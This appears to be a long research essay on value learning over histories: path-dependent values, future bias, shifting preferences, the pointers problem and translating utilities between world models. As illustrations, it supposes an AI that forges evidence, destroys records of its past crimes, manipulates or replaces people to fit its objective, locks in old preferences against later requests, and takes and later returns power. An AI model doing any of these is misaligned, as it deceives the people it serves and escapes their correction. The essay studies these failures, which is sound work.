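If designers can state the order of events they want but can't assign numerical rewards to it, they can have a program compare histories. Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, use a finite-state diagram to judge which of two histories has completed more subgoals in the right order, then learn a reward from these judgements as in RLHF. Because no human evaluates the histories, the method can't discover a preference that nobody has written into the diagram.

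### Present records and the real past

A learner that looks only at the present state of the world can be wrong about who rightfully owns something. Let xₜ be everything about the world at time t that affects what people can observe, and let hₜ be something they care about that has no such effect, such as rightful ownership. The present is enough to determine hₜ if hₜ depends on xₜ alone, but if it also depends on hₜ₋₁, the learner needs the whole sequence x₀, x₁, …, xₜ, because h leaves no traces of its own. Values that depend on h are then *path-dependent*, meaning that two worlds with the same xₜ may differ in value because of their histories.

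A learner that only has to predict observations can leave h out without losing any accuracy. When people teach it about ownership, the best match for "owner" in its model may be the name in the land register. It would then learn that changing the register changes who owns the house. More generally, an AI might find it easier to convince people that the past was good than to act in a way that makes it good.

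The argument covers fewer cases than it first seems to. An apple that Ana left in her kitchen is still there, out of sight, and would affect what she saw if she went home, so it belongs in x. The same is true of her father's illness. Ana needs memory to know about the apple and the illness, but both are part of the present state of the world.

Whether a variable has effects also depends on the model. In Ana's model, her father winces because he is in pain. A detailed enough physical model might predict the wince from nerves and muscles without mentioning pain. This makes the argument more worrying in one respect, because a powerful AI could leave out of its model something that Ana considers an ordinary cause.

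An assistant doesn't have to remember the whole past to know who rightfully owns the house. A reward machine could track the house with a single entry for the rightful owner, which changes after a valid sale, gift or inheritance and stays the same after a theft. An assistant that had followed the house from the beginning could forget everything else. One that arrives today has to infer the entry, and can use the register as evidence, as Ana uses the phone call. Bank statements, letters and witnesses may be better evidence. If the laws of nature never allowed two different pasts to lead to the same present, a complete description of the present would also determine the rightful owner, though no learner will ever have one.

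Courts correct an ownership register when they discover a forgery, and they would have no reason to do so if the register made someone the owner. So a learner that finds the records has not found all there is to ownership, even if ownership is a convention that people can only run through records in practice.

A learner also needs to see such corrections. Suppose it has 100 examples of ownership, including two forged entries that a court overturned. Parac and colleagues score a rule by adding its length to a penalty, here 1 for each unexplained example, and the lowest score is best. If "the owner is the person in the register" has length 3 and a rule that traces valid transfers has length 8, the register rule scores 5 and the transfer rule scores 8, so the learner picks the register rule. With ten forgeries, the register rule would score 13 and the learner would pick the transfer rule. In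 Parac and colleagues' experiments, small penalties produced machines too simple to solve the task reliably. People who want an AI to respect the real history should therefore include many cases in which the records are wrong, and penalize mistakes on them heavily. This won't help with forgeries that the labelers missed.

### Utilities that no program can compute

Utilities over histories face a further limit if the history never ends, because a program can read only a finite part of it before giving an answer. With discounted rewards, a finite part is enough for a good approximation. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the rewards after the first 44 steps add less than 0.1 to the return.

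The *procrastination paradox* describes a preference without this property. Someone wants to press a button as late as possible, but never pressing it is the worst outcome. Let the utility be 1 − 1/n if they press it on day n, and 0 if they never do. Suppose a program could compute this utility to within 0.1. Given a history in which nobody ever presses the button, it must output at most 0.1 after reading some finite number of days, say 1,000. Now change the history so that someone presses the button on day 2,000. The program reads the same first 1,000 days and gives the same output, but the correct value is now 0.9995, so no such program can exist.

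A utility based on the lowest week fails in the same way if the weeks never end, because a terrible week may follow any number of good ones. The memory variable gives the lowest score so far, but no program can determine from a finite record that this will remain the lowest. Discounting the falls in the score would make the utility computable, but it would also reward an assistant for postponing them.

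Another solution is to define utility on events instead of complete histories. An event is anything the agent can think about, such as "he never has a terrible week". In the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, the value of an event is the average value of the ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities. If Ana's assistant gives that event a probability of 0.3 and a value of 10, and gives its opposite a value of 2, it can calculate an overall value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 without reading an infinite record. Its probabilities have to be coherent, which means that no set of bets it would accept guarantees it a loss.

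Coherence is a weak requirement that many different probabilities satisfy. It also doesn't determine when the agent in the paradox should act. As long as the agent is confident that it will press the button tomorrow, it does better to wait today, and it can reason the same way every day.

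## Preferences about the past and the future

On Monday, Ana dreads the painful operation that her father will have on Wednesday. By Friday it is over, and she hardly thinks about the pain. To describe what has changed, we need two time indices. The *holding time* t of a preference is when the person has it, and the *target time* τ is the time it is about. If w(t, τ) is the weight that Ana gives at time t to her father's wellbeing at time τ, her utility at time t is

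Uₜ = Σ_τ w(t, τ) × W_τ

Suppose she gives that Wednesday a weight of 1 on Monday and 0.05 on Friday. To find out why the weight fell, we can look at the weight she gives on Friday to the following Wednesday. If that is 1, the operation matters less to her because it is over. If it is also 0.05, she has come to care less about her father.

A person may not know whether the target time is past or future. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, imagines that he parted in anger from a friend who is now dying abroad, and that he has written to ask her forgiveness. A week later he doesn't know whether she is still alive. He wants the letter to reach her before she dies, and doesn't care whether both events are past or still to come. In ordinary English this is a desire if she is alive and a hope if she is dead, but Parfit argues that the state of mind is the same in both cases.

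### Final states, future histories and complete histories

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes distinguishes preferences over future states from all other kinds. Someone with a preference over future states chooses actions by how the world will be when those actions are finished, or long afterwards. Other preferences can also depend on what happens along the way. For example, an AI that wants humans to end up in control could satisfy that preference by taking power from them now and returning it much later, but this would violate a preference for humans to remain in control.

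Byrnes suggests that an AI could score every plan on both its final result and whether humans stay in control throughout. He concedes that an AI with preferences only about future states would be better at bringing those states about. One commenter objected that nobody can test the proposal until someone writes it down mathematically. Another pointed out that earlier research on AI systems that let people switch them off had already used utilities over histories.

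A utility function over complete histories also depends on what has already happened. Suppose the father's last week scored 4 out of 10. With a painful course of exercises, this week would score 0 and next week 10. With a gentler course, they would score 6 and 7.

| What the objective adds up | Painful course | Gentler course |
|---|---|---|
| Final state (next week) | 10 | 7 |
| Future history (this week and next) | 10 | 13 |
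| Complete history (all three weeks) | 14 | 17 |

The final state favours the painful course, and the other two objectives favour the gentler one. Including last week adds 4 to both courses, so it doesn't change the choice.

### Why a utility over histories can explain anything

Kosoy pointed out that rewards with an unrestricted memory can make any policy optimal. Byrnes describes a similar result for utilities over histories, from Shah's 2018 *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. For example, a restaurant customer might repeatedly pay a cent to exchange a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to change back. He is wasting his money if he cares which pizza he ends up with, but not if he enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen.

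To prove this, take any rule π for choosing actions, and let U(h) be 1 if every action in the history h is the one π prescribes at that point, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows π always gets 1, and no other rule can do better.

A utility of this kind is no use to a learner. Over ten weekly calls, Ana might have to decide whether to book the nurse after any of 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 different records of cheerful and gloomy tones. A learner who watches her for ten weeks sees only ten of these decisions. An unrestricted utility can fit all ten perfectly and imply anything about the other 2,036.

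Before it sees the data, the learner therefore has to restrict which features of a history can affect utility. Allowing only final states is not enough, because a detailed final state includes memories and records of most of what happened, such as the waiter's memory of running. A more useful restriction would allow only features that people plausibly care about, such as the father's wellbeing in each week, whether Ana has kept her promises to him, and whether her beliefs about him are true. If each feature has one weight, a few choices are enough to estimate the weights, and later choices can show that the model is wrong.

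### Why choices cannot reveal a separate past term

The table of three weeks is an instance of a general result. Divide a history into the part before a choice, p, and the part after it, f. Suppose that utility is the sum of a past term and a future term,

U(p, f) = V(p) + F(f)

and that nothing the person can do affects the past, so P(p) is the same for every action. The expected utility of action a is then

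E[U | a] = Σ_p P(p) V(p) + E[F(f) | a]

The sum over p is the same for every action, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

E[U | a] − E[U | b] = E[F(f) | a] − E[F(f) | b]

V has disappeared, so multiplying it by a thousand or reversing its sign would not change any choice. Inconsistent choices don't reveal V either, because softmax probabilities also depend only on differences in expected utility. Even if Ana wished that her father had suffered last year, nothing she did for him now would show it. Her beliefs about last year can still affect her choices by changing what she expects to happen next.

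*Preferring Pains to be Past* (2007), a blog post about Parfit's work, questions what a preference about the past could be, beyond a feeling such as relief, since no possible choice would reveal it. The post suggests imagining impossible choices, involving time travel or divine intervention. Parfit had already argued that people can desire things that no possible act could bring about. His example was the Pythagoreans, who wanted the square root of two to be a rational number, which not even an omnipotent god could have arranged.

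A learner can find out about V by asking Ana to compare two complete histories that differ only in what happened last year, because the past terms then differ and so don't cancel. The learner could also look at what she chose before last year began, but those choices reveal the weight she gave that year then, which may differ from the weight she gives it now.

### A wish from the past

The proof assumes that utility is the sum of a past term and a future term. The past can guide action when the value of what someone does now depends on what happened earlier.

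Years ago, Ana's father told her where he wanted to live once he could no longer look after himself. He asked either to stay in his village or to move near her, but she can't remember which, and he is now too confused to say. Honouring his wish is worth 10 to her. Moving him near her adds 3 whatever he asked for, because she could visit more often.

| | He asked to stay | He asked to move |
|---|---|---|
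| He stays | 10 | 0 |
| He moves | 3 | 13 |

Ana assigns "stay" a probability of 0.7. Letting him stay then scores 0.7 × 10 = 7, and moving him scores 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 13 = 6, so she lets him stay. At a probability of 0.6, staying scores 6 and moving scores 7, so she moves him. The two options are equal at 0.65. Her decision depends on her belief about a conversation that took place long ago, which she can't change.

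Her choices now are evidence of how much she values the past. If an observer knows her beliefs and sees that she would let him stay at 0.7 but move him at 0.6, they can infer that the benefit of moving him is worth between 0.2 and 0.4 times as much to her as honouring his wish.

Learning about the past is also valuable. An old letter that settled the question would raise Ana's expected utility from 7 to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 13 = 10.9, so it is worth 3.9 to her. An assistant that optimized only her estimated utility could forge a letter in which he asks to move. Ana would then expect a utility of 13, but the expected true utility, given the evidence she had before the forgery, would be 6.

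The father no longer remembers making the wish, so the 10 makes sense only if Ana cares about more than his experiences. If she cared only about those, she would choose the home where he was likely to be happier.

### A ruler that erases evidence

In an earlier example, an AI ruler hid its past crimes because its citizens could not be harmed by what they couldn't detect. The ruler can do the same if its objective depends only on present and future states, even if it correctly represents those states.

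Suppose the ruler once imprisoned innocent people, and the surviving records distress its citizens. If only the present and future count, keeping the records scores −5 because of this distress and destroying them scores −1, so the ruler destroys them.

Counting the past as well, with a penalty of 100 for the imprisonment, does not protect the records. The scores become −105 and −101, so the ruler still destroys them. The cancellation proof shows that no separate penalty for past events, however large, can protect the evidence of those events.

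A value that connects the present to the past would protect the records. With a penalty of 10 if citizens have false beliefs about what happened, keeping the records scores −105 and destroying them scores −111. Valuing compensation for the victims could have the same effect, because the ruler would need the records to know whom to compensate. As with ownership and the land register, the penalty for false beliefs has to refer to the events themselves and not to the official records, which the ruler could rewrite.

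The penalty of 100 does matter before the crime, because it gives a ruler that adds up the whole history a reason not to imprison anyone. A ruler that cares only about the final state may have no such reason if it can release the prisoners and remove every trace in time.

### Past and future operations

Ana's relief on Friday is an example of *future bias*, a preference for pain to be in the past and pleasure in the future. In his best-known case, Parfit imagines waking up in a hospital where patients have to stay awake during a painful but completely safe operation, and then take a drug that makes them forget it. A nurse tells him that he either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today. He would be greatly relieved to learn that he had already had the ten-hour operation.

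If the weight of an hour of pain depends only on whether it is past or future, his preference means that a past hour has less than a tenth of the weight of a future one. Parfit adds a second case without the drug, to show that forgetting makes no difference. In this case, he either suffered for five hours yesterday and is finished, or suffered for two hours yesterday and has another hour to come. He would again prefer the pain to be over, but this preference requires a smaller bias. If a past hour has weight w relative to a future hour, then 5w must be less than 2w + 1, so w only has to be less than a third.

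One might explain the bias by the fact that we can't affect the past. Parfit replies that a prisoner who is certain to be tortured this afternoon can't affect that either, but doesn't feel about the torture as he would if it were already over. A defender could say that caring more about the future is useful in general, and that our attitudes can't adapt to every exception. Parfit answers that the same reasoning would justify caring more about the near future than the distant future, because we have less time to affect what happens soon.

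The bias doesn't apply to everything. Parfit excludes events that cause pride or shame. Hare (2013), in *Time*, finds that he wouldn't care whether his wife's infidelity or a Super Bowl victory by the New York Jets was in the immediate past or the immediate future, though he would consider either very bad. His attitude to other people's pain varies. Suppose his daughter either had her wisdom teeth out yesterday under a weak anaesthetic or will have them out today under a stronger one. If he is visiting her at college, he hopes she had the more painful operation yesterday, but if she is on a distant retreat and he won't hear from her for two months, he hopes she will have the less painful one today.

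Hare shows that these attitudes are inconsistent when he doesn't know where she is. He flies to one monastery and his wife to another. He is better at calming their daughter before an operation, and his wife is better at comforting her afterwards. There are four possibilities:

| | Hare is with her | His wife is with her |
|---|---|---|
| She has had the more painful operation | A | B |
| She will have the less painful operation | C | D |

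He prefers B to A, because his wife gives better comfort afterwards, and A to C, because when his daughter is near he wants her pain to be over. He prefers C to D, because he is better at calming her beforehand, and D to B, because when she is far away he wants her to suffer as little as possible in total. These preferences form a circle. Hare (2008), in *A puzzle about other-directed time-bias*, concludes that it is irrational to be too selective about when one is time-biased for other people. An assistant would end up with the same circular preferences if it learned one attitude from Ana's visits to her father and another from the months between them.

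### What experiments have found

Philosophers expected people to care whether their own experiences were in the past or the future, but not whether other people's were. Early evidence seemed to support this. When Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson (2008) asked what pay would be fair for a session of boring data entry, people wanted 60% more for themselves if the work was still to come than if they had already done it. For a stranger, they recommended the same pay in both cases.

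Greene, Latham and colleagues (2021), in *On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse*, tested the prediction with unequal amounts. Participants imagined an astronaut halfway through a ten-year voyage. The astronaut was either the participant or a man called Freddie. Either the ship had already served a certain meal ten times, most recently yesterday, or it would serve that meal only once, tomorrow. The meal was either the astronaut's favourite or the one they most disliked. The researchers excluded 220 people, who had not answered the questions or had failed an attention check, and analysed the answers of the other 302:

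| | Future-biased | Neutral answer | Preferred the better total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disliked meal, self | 62.5% | 19.3% | 18.2% |
| Disliked meal, Freddie | 77.1% | 10.0% | 12.9% |
| Favourite meal, self | 12.9% | 21.4% | 65.7% |
| Favourite meal, Freddie | 16.2% | 18.9% | 64.9% |

Most participants would rather have had ten bad meals than have one still to come, but most would also rather have had ten good meals than look forward to one. The results did not differ significantly between versions where the astronaut was the participant and versions where it was Freddie. The results for good meals count against the philosopher Meghan Sullivan's suggestion that people give past experiences no weight. Most people seem to give a past bad meal less than a tenth of the weight of a future one, and a past good meal more than a tenth.

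Greene and colleagues suggest that the results differ from those of the earlier study because people who know enough about someone may imagine themselves in that person's place, and participants knew nothing about the stranger doing data entry. If this is right, Ana is likely to be future-biased about her father, whom she knows well.

These numbers may not apply to serious suffering, since a disliked meal is much milder than ten hours of surgery. The researchers also had to exclude 42% of their participants. The answers also depend on the method. In *Why are people so darn past biased?*, the same four researchers report that an attempt to replicate earlier work with a different method produced far more bias towards the past. They doubt how far Parfit's example generalises. In *Future bias in action*, Latham and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,462 people and found significantly less future bias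 in scenarios where people could affect their own past experiences. This suggests that people care less about the past partly because they cannot affect it.

### Should a learner copy the bias?

If utility is separable over time, the weight an assistant gives to past pain doesn't affect its choices, but the bias does matter when combined with risk aversion. Greene and colleagues cite Tom Dougherty's argument that this combination can leave people worse off, and the following example shows how.

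A coin toss assigns Ana's father to one of two treatments. The early treatment causes four hours of pain on Tuesday and one on Thursday, and the late treatment causes three hours on Thursday. A drug makes him forget Tuesday, so on Wednesday he still doesn't know which treatment he is having. He is averse to risk, which we can model as minimising the expected square of his hours of pain. On Monday, a doctor offers him a tablet that shortens Thursday's pain by 0.5 hours in the early treatment but lengthens it by 0.6 hours in the late one. On Wednesday, she offers him a tablet that does the reverse.

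| Total hours of pain | Early treatment | Late treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No tablets | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Monday's tablet | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Both tablets | 5.1 | 3.1 |

On Monday, when all the pain is in the future, he takes the first tablet because it lowers the expected square of his total hours of pain from 17 to 16.6. On Wednesday he ignores any pain he had on Tuesday. He faces either 0.5 or 3.6 more hours of pain, and takes the second tablet to change these to 1.1 or 3.1. Whichever treatment he has, he ends up with six minutes more pain than if he had taken neither tablet. If he had counted Tuesday's pain, he would have refused the second tablet. Counting past pain changes his choice because the square of the total can't be split into a past term plus a future term.

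The bias could do far more damage through feedback. Suppose that Ana rates her father's care every Friday, giving each hour of his past pain a weight of 0.05 and each hour of his future pain a weight of 1. Ten hours of pain on Wednesday lower her rating by 0.5, and one hour on Saturday lowers it by 1. An assistant that learns from these ratings without accounting for when she gives them will choose the ten hours. On Monday, when both options are in the future, Ana would choose the one hour. The cancellation proof doesn't rule this out, because the assistant is using her Friday weights to make a decision on Monday, when the pain is still avoidable.

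For this reason, a learner should record the holding time of every judgement. To decide between pains at different times, it should use the weights that people give when both pains are still in the future. It still needs to model the bias to predict what people will say, much as earlier models allowed for people whose plans are inconsistent over time. The bias also affects how people feel. An assistant that knows Ana's operation is over should tell her promptly, because the news will relieve her.

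None of this requires the learner to decide whether future bias is irrational. Hare knows of no argument for the bias that would persuade someone who lacked it, but he thinks the usual objection that it is arbitrary has force only for people who already hold a particular view of time. Parfit thinks the bias is bad for us. He imagines a man called Timeless, who enjoys looking back on pleasures as much as looking forward to them, and who is as distressed by past agony as by agony to come. Timeless could safely forget most of the bad things that had happened to him, and as he grew old he would have more and more to look back on. But Parfit also points out that grief is bad for us without being irrational. His argument might give Ana a reason to try to change her attitude, but it doesn't permit an assistant to change it for her.

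### Whose preferences count when they change

People also change their minds about what they want. Dai's *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* begins with a question from another forum about whether it would be easier to change people's preferences than to make the world match them. An AI whose objective adds up the utilities of everyone who ever exists in a history might kill the people alive now and replace them with others who are easier to please, or persuade the present population to like things as they are.

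Dai then considers an objective that counts only the people who exist when the AI makes a decision. This removes the AI's reason to create easily satisfied people, but the objective changes as people are born and die. An AI that foresaw this would alter itself to keep serving the people who existed at that time. Later generations would then count only as far as those people cared about them.

The same problem can arise with one person. Suppose that in January Ana's father values living in the village at 10 and living in town at 4. By June, after making friends on his visits to town, he will value living in the village at 5 and living in town at 9.

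| | Village | Town |
|---|---|---|
| January preferences | 10 | 4 |
| June preferences | 5 | 9 |

An assistant that always adopts his current preferences would keep him in the village in January and move him to town in June. But in January it can foresee the move, which would lose 6 by his January preferences. It therefore has a reason to keep the January preferences as its objective permanently and ignore him when he asks to move in June.

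One commenter on Dai's post replied that only a badly programmed AI would do this, because "the preferences people have at each time" and "the preferences people have now" are different objectives. An assistant with the first objective would score June by what he wants in June, so it would have no reason to fix anything in January, but it would have a reason to influence what he wants in June. If it could talk him into valuing a cheap care home at 12, it would choose that over either of the places he actually likes.

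A third possibility is to score June by the preferences he would have had in June if the assistant had left them alone. If he changed his mind on his own, that would count, but the assistant could not raise its score by manipulating him. "Leaving them alone" is hard to define, though. If the assistant drove him to town and he made friends there, the assistant influenced him, but few people would call that manipulation.

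Researchers also disagree about whether there are any preferences to learn at the start. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person's values already exist and explain their behaviour. The values are then in the assistant's past, so its actions cannot change them. This assumption is plausible for the father's wish to be comfortable tonight, but less so for his preferences about the distant future, which he may form only by thinking about them. If so, the assistant has to decide which process of reflection to trust, and its own questions may affect the result. One could reply that the conclusions of such a process matter to him only if he already cares about what he would conclude, so the relevant value exists from the start. The assistant would then begin by learning his views about how he should make up his mind.

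*Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) treats changing priorities as a hidden state. Its agent has several objectives and a belief about how much weight each should have at the moment. A neural network updates this belief from the agent's recent history. The agent then samples several sets of weights and acts on the one with the highest predicted value. In one test, the agent waits in a queue for food and has to balance fairness against its falling energy. In another, it crosses a maze in which deadlines, hazards and energy costs suddenly change.

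The agent succeeded in 39.95% of the queue episodes, compared with 25.10% for the best competing method in the main comparison. In the maze, it succeeded in 59.04% of episodes, compared with 1.12%. Fixed priorities do badly in these environments. But both environments are simulations, and the agent infers weights for itself, so the results don't show that the method can discover what a person wants.

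Using the method for that purpose would be risky for two reasons. It chooses the weights with the highest expected value, and its training discourages the agent from caring about objectives it can't currently achieve. Suppose that the best available care would give Ana's father 2 out of 10 for comfort and 8 for company. Weights of 0.8 on comfort and 0.2 on company give a value of 3.2, and the reverse gives 6.8, so the agent would choose the reverse. Dai worried about this easy solution of changing the preference to fit the world. Ana might care more about her father's comfort when it is hard to provide, and an assistant that inferred her priorities in this way would stop looking for a better painkiller.

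## What a hidden variable refers to when the person's world model is wrong

Until now, Ana and her assistant have shared a world model. They could disagree about how likely it was that her father was well, but both used the variable W to mean the same thing. A real assistant would build its own model from its own data. That model might contain hormone levels, sleep patterns and nerve signals but nothing that corresponds to wellbeing. Ana's model could also be mistaken, so some of her preferences might be about things that don't exist.

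### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth considers an idealised person who has a causal model of the world and chooses actions to maximise E[u(X)], where X stands for the variables in that model. His argument rests on four claims:

1. The inputs to a person's values are the high-level things in their world model, such as people and trees. They are not sense data, and they are not molecules or fields either, since people had values long before anyone knew about quantum physics.
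2. Most of these variables are hidden. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago has had a happy life, and never find out.
3. People want the variables to have certain true values, and don't merely want to estimate that they do.
4. The variables belong to a model, and a model can include things that don't exist.

The third claim seems to require that each variable correspond to something real, but the fourth is that some variables don't. A variable with no counterpart has no true value for an AI to change, but to the person it still seems to refer to something in the world, as a name does. The *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, or in another agent's model, a person's variables correspond to, if any, and what "correspond" means.

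An AI that plans with the person's world model will make predictions as poor as theirs, but a better model may lack the variables that the person's values depend on. The AI also can't rely on a list of the variables the person has in mind, because people work out the details of their world models only when they need them. For example, a person can value the happiness of someone they have never thought about.

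### Hidden atrocities and happy ghosts

Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is happening in a distant country. If none of the pictures show it, the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. If one shows a news report about mass graves, the person ranks that world low. A learner could fit all these answers by concluding that the person objects to mass graves appearing in the news, and would then prefer unreported killings to reported ones.

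The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask the person to rank them. But this works only if the person has an accurate world model, can fit the actions into it, and can foresee all the important consequences. Someone from a premodern society, for example, might have no way to think about genetic engineering.

In the genocide example, the AI has linked the person's ranking to the wrong variable, but a right one exists, because a good model of the world will include whether people die. When the person's ranking is about ghosts, there is no right variable for the AI to find, because ghosts don't exist.

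Suppose a man spends 20 euros a month on incense to please the ghosts of his ancestors. The incense is worth 50 euros to him if the ghosts exist and 5 if they don't, because he also likes the smell. He should buy it if he thinks the probability of ghosts is above one third, since at one third its expected value equals its price (50/3 + 5 × 2/3 = 20). An assistant that knows there are no ghosts can work out that the incense is worth only 5 euros to him and save him the money. His false belief causes no special difficulty here, because his utility function already covers a world without ghosts.

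The assistant still has to learn the figure of 5. If the man is certain that ghosts exist, his purchases show only that incense for real ghosts is worth at least 20 to him. He might also burn it because he likes it or because his neighbours expect it, and the assistant can't separate these motives using his purchases alone.

It is harder to know what to do if he says he is honest and works hard for his ancestors' approval. He would adjust somehow if he stopped believing in ghosts, but he might not trust now how he would react then. Even if the assistant could predict his reaction perfectly, it would not know whether to treat it as what he wants or as a mistake made in distress. The problem may be limited, since some of his values, such as wanting to protect his children, probably don't depend on ghosts. For the values that do, measuring his preferences is not enough, and he needs help thinking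 the matter through.

### Errors in the AI's model and in the person's

Steinhardt's earlier paper *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* places the error in the AI's model. Steinhardt calls a model *mis-specified* if no setting of its parameters gives the true distribution of the data. Such a model may predict well and still be wrong about its hidden variables. When an AI learns a person's preferences, one of these variables is the person's utility function.

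His example is a model of what people drink that leaves out the weather. Suppose someone chooses a cold drink over a hot one 80% of the time on warm days and 20% of the time on cool ones, and that three quarters of the recorded days are warm. Overall, they choose cold drinks 65% of the time. Using the softmax rule with σ = 1, the model infers that a cold drink is worth 0.62 more than a hot one. The true difference is 1.39 on warm days and −1.39 on cool ones, so 0.62 is never correct. More records from the same mix of days will make the model more confident in this estimate. In winter it will still predict 65%, when the true figure is 20%.

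Steinhardt suggests judging a hidden variable by how well it predicts behaviour in many different situations, including ones that didn't occur. The model would then have to be right about every part of the utility function that could affect a choice. He admits it is unclear how to train a model this way, because nobody observes the situations that didn't occur. One commenter replied that an AI capable of science would notice the poor fit and look for a better model, just as a person would stop fitting a straight line to a curve. This is plausible for the drinks, because data from a single winter would reveal the error, but less plausible for errors that no available data would reveal.

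Steinhardt and Evans extend the warning to other parts of inverse reinforcement learning. A learner can have a good model of human biases and still go wrong, for example because it sees only a short stretch of each person's behaviour.

Wentworth thinks the problem is worse than this, because the utility function's inputs come from the person's model, which the AI's designers don't choose. Better data and a better class of models could correct the error in the drinks example, but if a person has preferences about ghosts, neither would give those preferences anything real to refer to. An assistant may face both kinds of error and will find them hard to tell apart. If Ana's choices don't fit any simple function of the assistant's variables, the assistant may have left something out, or Ana may be tracking something that doesn't exist.

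### Does a capable model already have the right concepts?

The difficulty specific to this section is *ontology mismatch*, where two agents divide the world into different things. The pointers problem is easy to confuse with three other difficulties, which would remain even if everyone shared the same concepts. First, people can't inspect a whole world, so even a perfect copy of Ana's judgement could approve a plan with faults she would never have had time to find. Second, her choices are consistent with many sets of values. Third, an AI whose goal is "whatever Ana wants" may have a reason to change what she wants.

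Depression may be a real example. Many psychologists think it is a group of problems, such as poor sleep and low mood, that reinforce each other, rather than one hidden cause. Suppose people could think of it only as a single thing, and asked for help from an AI whose model contained the separate problems and their links. The AI could probably help them better than they could help themselves. But it would need a way to decide what counts as getting rid of depression, and convincing people that they had been cured would not be enough.

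One reply is that a capable AI will have our concepts anyway, since they are useful for predicting the world. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, collect evidence for this convergence. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what a word could mean. Researchers find many interpretable structures inside neural networks, and different networks seem to develop similar internal representations.

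Doing well on tests of a concept is weaker evidence. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that an exam designed for people is a valid test of a language model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways people do. Otherwise the model may answer the questions correctly and still have a concept that no human would have. Some language models classify several vegetables as fruit, or non-weapons as weapons.

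Even if the model contains the concept, the learner still has to identify it. A model good enough to represent the father's wellbeing can probably also represent how he sounds, what his doctor has written and what Ana believes. In ordinary weeks these all agree. If the training data come only from ordinary weeks, a larger model will not help the learner choose among them, and may add more candidates.

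Ana could also judge the assistant's concept from her own point of view. If she guessed from the phone call alone, she would be right about her father in 80% of weeks. If she had good reason to think that the assistant was right in 95% of them, she could sensibly prefer its estimate to her own, as people defer to a good doctor. The estimate must be reliably linked to W rather than to her opinion, because an assistant that always agreed with her would be right only 80% of the time. Ana can apply this standard without understanding the assistant's model, but her beliefs about the assistant must be sound, so the standard may fail in the cases where her own model is most mistaken.

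### Translating a utility function between models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the term *ontological crisis* for what happens when an agent's utility function refers to one model and the agent replaces that model with a better one. In the paper's example, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer specifies what it should do. Hibbard's agent, which had to match a description to a variable it had learned, faced a mild version of this problem.

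De Blanc considers models with finitely many hidden states. Each model has a matrix Tˣ for each action x, with the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix A with the probability of each observation in each state. The actions and observations stay the same when the model changes. The aim is to find a map φ that assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. If U₀ is the old utility function, the new one is

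U₁(s) = Σ_r φ(r | s) × U₀(r)

where r ranges over the old states. To choose φ, he adds a second map ψ from the old model to the new one, and looks for the pair that makes each model the best possible simulation of the other:

T₁ˣ ≈ ψ T₀ˣ φ  and  T₀ˣ ≈ φ T₁ˣ ψ, for every action x

A₁ ≈ A₀ φ  and  A₀ ≈ A₁ ψ

Under the first condition, an agent could predict the result of an action in the new model by translating the present state into the old model, predicting the result there, and translating it back. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and minimises the total.

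He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A program started from random maps and improved them step by step. It found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave this translation:

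| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal was the right-hand end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal had been old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The translated goal is the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as hoped. The last row applies the same map to a goal on an interior square, which has no exact equivalent in the longer corridor, so its value spreads over two squares.

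De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is impractical for large models. A more basic weakness appears when we apply it to Ana. Let the old model have two kinds of week, good and poor, equally likely, with cheerful calls in 90% and 30% of them. The assistant discovers that there are really three kinds:

| | Well | Openly unwell | Unwell but hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
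| Chance of a cheerful call | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Best translation into the old model | good | poor | good |
| Translated value | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the weeks are independent of each other and of anything the assistant does, the translation in the table is the only one that satisfies all of de Blanc's conditions exactly. It counts a week of hidden suffering as good because it sounds like a good week on the phone. The method preserves the role a state plays in predictions, and in Ana's old model the only role of a good week was to explain cheerful calls. Evidence about how the states respond to actions could correct this, but only if the old model already predicted that good and poor weeks would respond differently.

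Kosoy's rewards avoid translation altogether, since they depend on what experiments would show, but they can't express a preference that no experiment could test.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell ask when translation is guaranteed to be possible. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice wants to be sure that her variable Λ is a function of whatever variable Bob uses. Her variable must then meet two conditions:

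- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so Λ explains everything they have in common.
- **Redundancy:** either X₁ or X₂ is enough to determine Λ.

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. Anyone can measure it from a single region, and once they know it, the details of one region give them almost no information about the details of another region far away.

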